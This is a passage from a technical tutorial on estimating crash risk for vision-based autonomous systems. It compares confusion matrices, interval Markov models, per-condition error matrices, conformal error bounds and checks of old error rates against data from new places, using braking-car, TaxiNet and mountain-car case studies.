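The same study added a check that runs while the aircraft moves. It looks for patterns inside the network that had accompanied large errors, and rejects the image if it finds one. The system then takes another picture, and stops the aircraft after ten rejections in a row. About 82% of the test images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76%. If rejections are independent, ten in a row have a probability of about three in 100 million. But if glare causes them, the next nine pictures will probably fail too, and the aircraft could stop on a large share of its runs, though stopping is safer than acting on a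 bad estimate.

### Ranges instead of single rates

If a network misses 100 obstacles in 1,000 independent images, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from 8.2% to 12.0%. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to carry such intervals through to the final probability, but their software couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours, and they left out errors that never appeared in the data.

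In their 2025 work on braking, Cleaveland and colleagues found a way to do this for longer runs. They build the stand-in in three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example 5 m wide.
2. Count the detections in each bin and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which never has less than the stated confidence. To be 95% confident about 20 bins at once, they would need 99.75% for each bin.
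3. Widen every interval, because the average rate in a bin may differ from the rate at any particular distance. They fit a smooth curve to all the data and extend each interval, at both ends, by the amount the curve changes across the bin.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, which works like a Markov chain except that each probability can lie anywhere in its range. The checker looks for the choices that make the car least safe and most safe, and outputs a range for the probability of avoiding a collision.

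If the example car's classifier misses 100 of 1,000 images in a single bin from 35 to 45 m, the measured rate gives a risk of one in a million, and the upper end of the confidence interval gives three in a million. If the fitted curve falls from 15% to 5% across the bin, step 3 adds ten percentage points, which raises the upper limit to 22% and the risk to about one in 9,000. Most of the caution therefore comes from the width of the bin. Narrower bins need less widening in step 3, but each contains fewer images, so the confidence intervals from step 2 grow.

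Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator with a YOLO11 network and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They drove towards the Prius 500 times at a steady 6 m/s, which produced 181,000 images. They then let the braking system control the car in another 500 runs, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car came too close to the Prius in 330 of these runs, so the probability of a collision was between 62% and 70%, with 95% confidence.

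The range from their model agreed with this result at every bin width they tried. Without step 3, the model agreed only when the bins were narrow. A model that used the measured rates without intervals never agreed, even with 181,000 images. This is strong evidence against treating a measured rate as exact, although it comes from one simulated car and one obstacle.

The guarantee holds only if step 3 adds enough. If the real detection rate changes more within a bin than the fitted curve does, the proof fails, and the method has no way to detect this. Cleaveland and colleagues say the assumption largely held in their tests. The range was very wide at large bin widths, so the guarantee can be valid but not very useful.

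Another weakness is that images from the same drive resemble each other. A 5 m bin in this study contains about 4,300 images, and for a miss rate of 10% the formula would give an interval of roughly 9% to 11%. If the classifier gets either all or none of the images from each drive right, there are only 500 independent observations, and the interval should run from 7.5% to 13%.

Related errors cause a bigger problem when the checker runs the model. The checker can choose the worst rate in each range, but it still draws each label independently. To reach the 10% risk of the car that misses all six images in glare, the upper limit on the miss rate would have to be 68%. A measured rate of 10%, with a few points added on either side, is far below that.

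### A separate matrix for each condition

If engineers know what makes errors cluster, they can measure error rates separately with and without that cause. Watson and colleagues did this for TaxiNet by dividing its images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

For each lighting condition and each true state, Watson and colleagues ran the network on the matching images, counted how often it returned each estimate, and divided by the number of images. The resulting rates differ greatly between bright and dark images. When the aircraft was left of the line and pointing straight ahead, the network got 475 bright images right and reported "on the line, pointing left" for 39. In dark images, it was right 125 times and gave that wrong answer 765 times.

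They then calculated the risk for taxi runs made of two segments, each 20 steps long. The aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%, and the figures assume the least favourable start that this allows:

| First segment | Second segment | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
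| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

The last row uses one matrix for all the images, as if the light changed at random at every step. It gives 30.7% for both a bright morning, when the risk is 3%, and a dark evening, when it is 55%. An operator who saw only this figure might ground the aircraft instead of limiting it to daylight.

Pooling distorts the average risk much less here than in the braking example. If half of all runs were bright throughout and the other half dark throughout, their average risk would be about 29%, close to the pooled figure. The distortion is smaller because the aircraft can fail after two bad estimates, while the car crashes only after six misses in a row. Assuming independence is more dangerous for systems that can survive many errors, because it makes long sequences of errors look almost impossible.

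Separate rates would also help with the car that meets glare on 1% of approaches. Its risk is 53% in glare and 0.6 in a million otherwise. Knowing this, engineers can have the car slow to below 19.0 m/s when the sun is low, so that the radar is enough.

Nobody knows the order of light and shade in advance, so Watson and colleagues also derived a limit for any order. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position with two properties. If the condition holds at the start of a segment, the risk during that segment is at most ε, whether it is bright or dark. And among the runs that haven't failed, the condition holds again at the end. The risk over k segments is then at most

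1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

They could prove this for bright and dark segments in any order with ε = 0.306. That limits the risk to 52% for two segments and 84% for five, which is correct but too high to reassure passengers. With bright segments only, ε can be 0.01, and the limit after ten segments is just under 10%.

Conditions can describe the track as well as the weather. In a second study of a model racing car, Watson and colleagues treated left turns, right turns and straights as three conditions. The failure probability was 33.8% for four left turns in a row and 6.9% for four right turns, so the car is much safer going round a track clockwise. They warn against taking the exact probabilities too seriously because their models of the vehicles are very simple.

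The method accounts only for causes of error that someone has listed. Within a dark segment, the model still draws each error independently. If half of the dark images also show a wet taxiway that reflects the lights, misses will cluster on wet evenings, but the "dark" matrix will average wet and dry evenings together.

### Limits that hold for a whole run

Conformal prediction doesn't need the list of causes because it treats each run as one observation. It uses the errors from past runs to calculate a limit on the next error.

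Say the braking car's network estimates the distance, and an engineer records 99 approaches and notes the largest error in each. If the next approach happens under the same circumstances, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. With a probability of 95%, it is therefore no larger than the 95th of the recorded errors, counting up from the smallest. For N runs and a permitted failure probability α, the limit is the error at position

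(N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

If that error is 4 m, a car that brakes at the first estimate of 40 m or less is safe at 20 m/s with at least 95% probability. This is because the car always takes an image between 33.3 and 35.3 m from the obstacle, and an error of up to 4 m makes the estimate in that image at most 39.3 m.

The errors within an approach can be related in any way. If glare spoils six images in one approach, the engineer counts one spoiled approach. But each approach then provides only one observation, so a limit that holds with 99.9% probability requires at least 999 recorded approaches, and one that fails only once in a million requires at least 999,999.

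A single limit for the whole drive is usually too loose. An error of 20 m does no harm when the obstacle is 200 m away, but with a single limit the analysis would have to allow for errors of 20 m at every distance. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the states into regions and compute a limit for each region from each run's largest error there. With five regions and a total failure probability of 5%, each region is allowed a failure probability of 1%. They then run reachability analysis, assuming that every error stays within its limit.

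A search program selects the regions to keep the limits tight where the system spends most of its time and early in the run, since early uncertainty grows with every later step.

Waite and colleagues used the mountain car as their test system, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth between two hills to climb one of them. A network estimated the car's position from a greyscale picture, and the controller received the true speed. They recorded 4,000 runs with blurred pictures, which the network had not seen in training. They used half of the runs to choose the regions and set the limits, and the other half for testing.

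| Limits on the error | Largest reachable set in 90 steps | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One limit everywhere | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Limits that change with time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Three regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With a smaller set, the analysis can prove more starting states safe. Using seven regions halved the size of the set compared with using limits that change with time, but the computation took five times as long because the analysis has to split whenever the set overlaps two regions.

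The guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, which requires the same controller. A car that brakes earlier encounters the obstacle at different distances and speeds, so changing the controller requires new recordings. The guarantee also doesn't cover the other 5% of runs, and a 5% risk per obstacle would be far too high for a braking car.

Scarbro and colleagues' conformal shield permits only actions that are safe for every predicted position. It has the same limitation, because its first calibration images come from runs with random actions. They suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but have not shown that this works. For a real network, they leave the guarantees for a single action and for a whole run to future work.

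The proven bound assumes perfect perception. If every permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, and the robot always has a permitted action, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this limit is 96%, so the guarantee is weak over long runs even with perfect perception.

### Checking old rates against a new place

All these rates come from particular roads, seasons and cameras. Before using them elsewhere, an engineer can collect labelled images in the new place and test whether the old model still fits. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* describes how to do this with an interval model. For each state, such as a distance bin, the procedure is:

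1. Start by treating all possible error rates as equally likely.
2. Update this belief with the counts from the new place.
3. Draw many plausible error rates from the updated belief.
4. Work out what share of them lies within the old model's intervals.

That share is the confidence that the old interval covers the new place. Take the example car's interval of 8.2% to 12.0% for misses, before any widening:

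| Images from the new place | Misses | Confidence that the old interval fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | about 95% |
| 1,000 | 150 | below 1% |
| 10 | 1 | about 16% |

The first and last rows have the same miss rate, but the last row's ten images are too few to support any conclusion. An ordinary statistical test would find no significant difference in that row, which a careless engineer might take as approval. The low confidence shows that the evidence is missing.

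The final guarantee has two levels, the confidence that the model fits and the probability of safety if it does. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* reports that the check reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones on a simulated route-following task and the mountain car.

Its recommendation to combine the states by taking their median confidence is more questionable. The median keeps a few states with little data from dragging the result down, but it also lets up to half of the states fit badly without affecting the result. For the braking car, only the images between 45 and 35 m matter at 20 m/s. With 5 m bins up to 60 m, these are two of the twelve bins, so the median could be high even if the network missed everything in both.

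Taking the lowest confidence instead would catch this case, but it would still overstate confidence in the model as a whole. If each of twelve independent bins fits with 95% confidence, all twelve fit with only 54% confidence. An engineer should use that joint figure or restrict the check to the bins in which an error can cause a crash.

The check also compares only the rates. Suppose misses on the old roads were independent, while on the new roads glare causes all of them. If the miss rate is 10% on both, the old interval appears to fit with 95% confidence, even though the risk has risen from one in a million to one in ten. To notice the change, the engineer would also have to compare runs of misses.

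### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it provides | Data in the case study | Errors that come together | When conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | An estimate of the risk | 11,108 images | Ignored | No warning |
| Interval model | A range for the risk, with a chosen confidence | 181,000 images from 500 drives | Mostly ignored | No warning |
| One matrix per condition | An estimate for each sequence of conditions, and a limit for any order | The 11,108 TaxiNet images, divided by light | Covered if the cause is on the list | Covered for listed conditions |
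| Conformal limits | A set of states that a whole run stays in, with a chosen probability | 2,000 runs to set the limits | Covered within each run | No warning; needs new runs |
| Check on new data | The confidence that an old interval model still fits | Labelled runs from the new place | Ignored | Detects changed rates |

For a car that can survive several misses, the choice of method should depend on whether errors cluster. Conformal limits are the safest of these methods if they do, but the number of recorded runs restricts them to fairly modest claims. Separate matrices are better for finding out what to fix, since they connect the risk to a cause. An interval model is a good choice if the engineer has checked on whole runs that the misses are close to independent.

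A Markov chain can also model some of the dependence between errors if its state includes the previous label. The chain has one miss rate after a miss and another after a detection, as in the third row of the first table. This doubles the number of states, and estimating the rates requires images in sequence. It captures errors that persist for a few images, but a cause that lasts for the whole approach, such as a dirty lens, has to be modeled with a separate state.

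None of these methods can support a risk estimate as low as one in a million from a few thousand recordings unless it assumes something about how the errors are related. When a safety report includes an estimate that low, this assumption deserves more attention than the measured error rate.

### When to keep the two extremes

The two extremes are the better choice when they give the same result. From 45 m, the example car is safe at 18 m/s and unsafe at 24 m/s with either the perfect or the worst-case classifier, so measuring the miss rate would not change the result at either speed.

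The two extremes are also better early in a project, when there may be no network to measure. An engineer who is still choosing the radar and the brakes can compute both charts in an afternoon. If the team retrains the network every week, it has to measure each new version but can keep using the same charts.

Measured error rates are a poor guide if somebody is trying to cause errors. If a person deliberately puts a misleading sticker on the back of a van, the network may miss that van in every image. The worst-case classifier covers this case because it can be wrong on every image.

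The last reason is a very strict target. To show directly that the car crashes on fewer than one approach in ten million, an engineer would need about 30 million recorded approaches without a crash. The engineer can check that a radar with a range of 34 m is enough at 20 m/s by calculating one stopping distance, without using any images.
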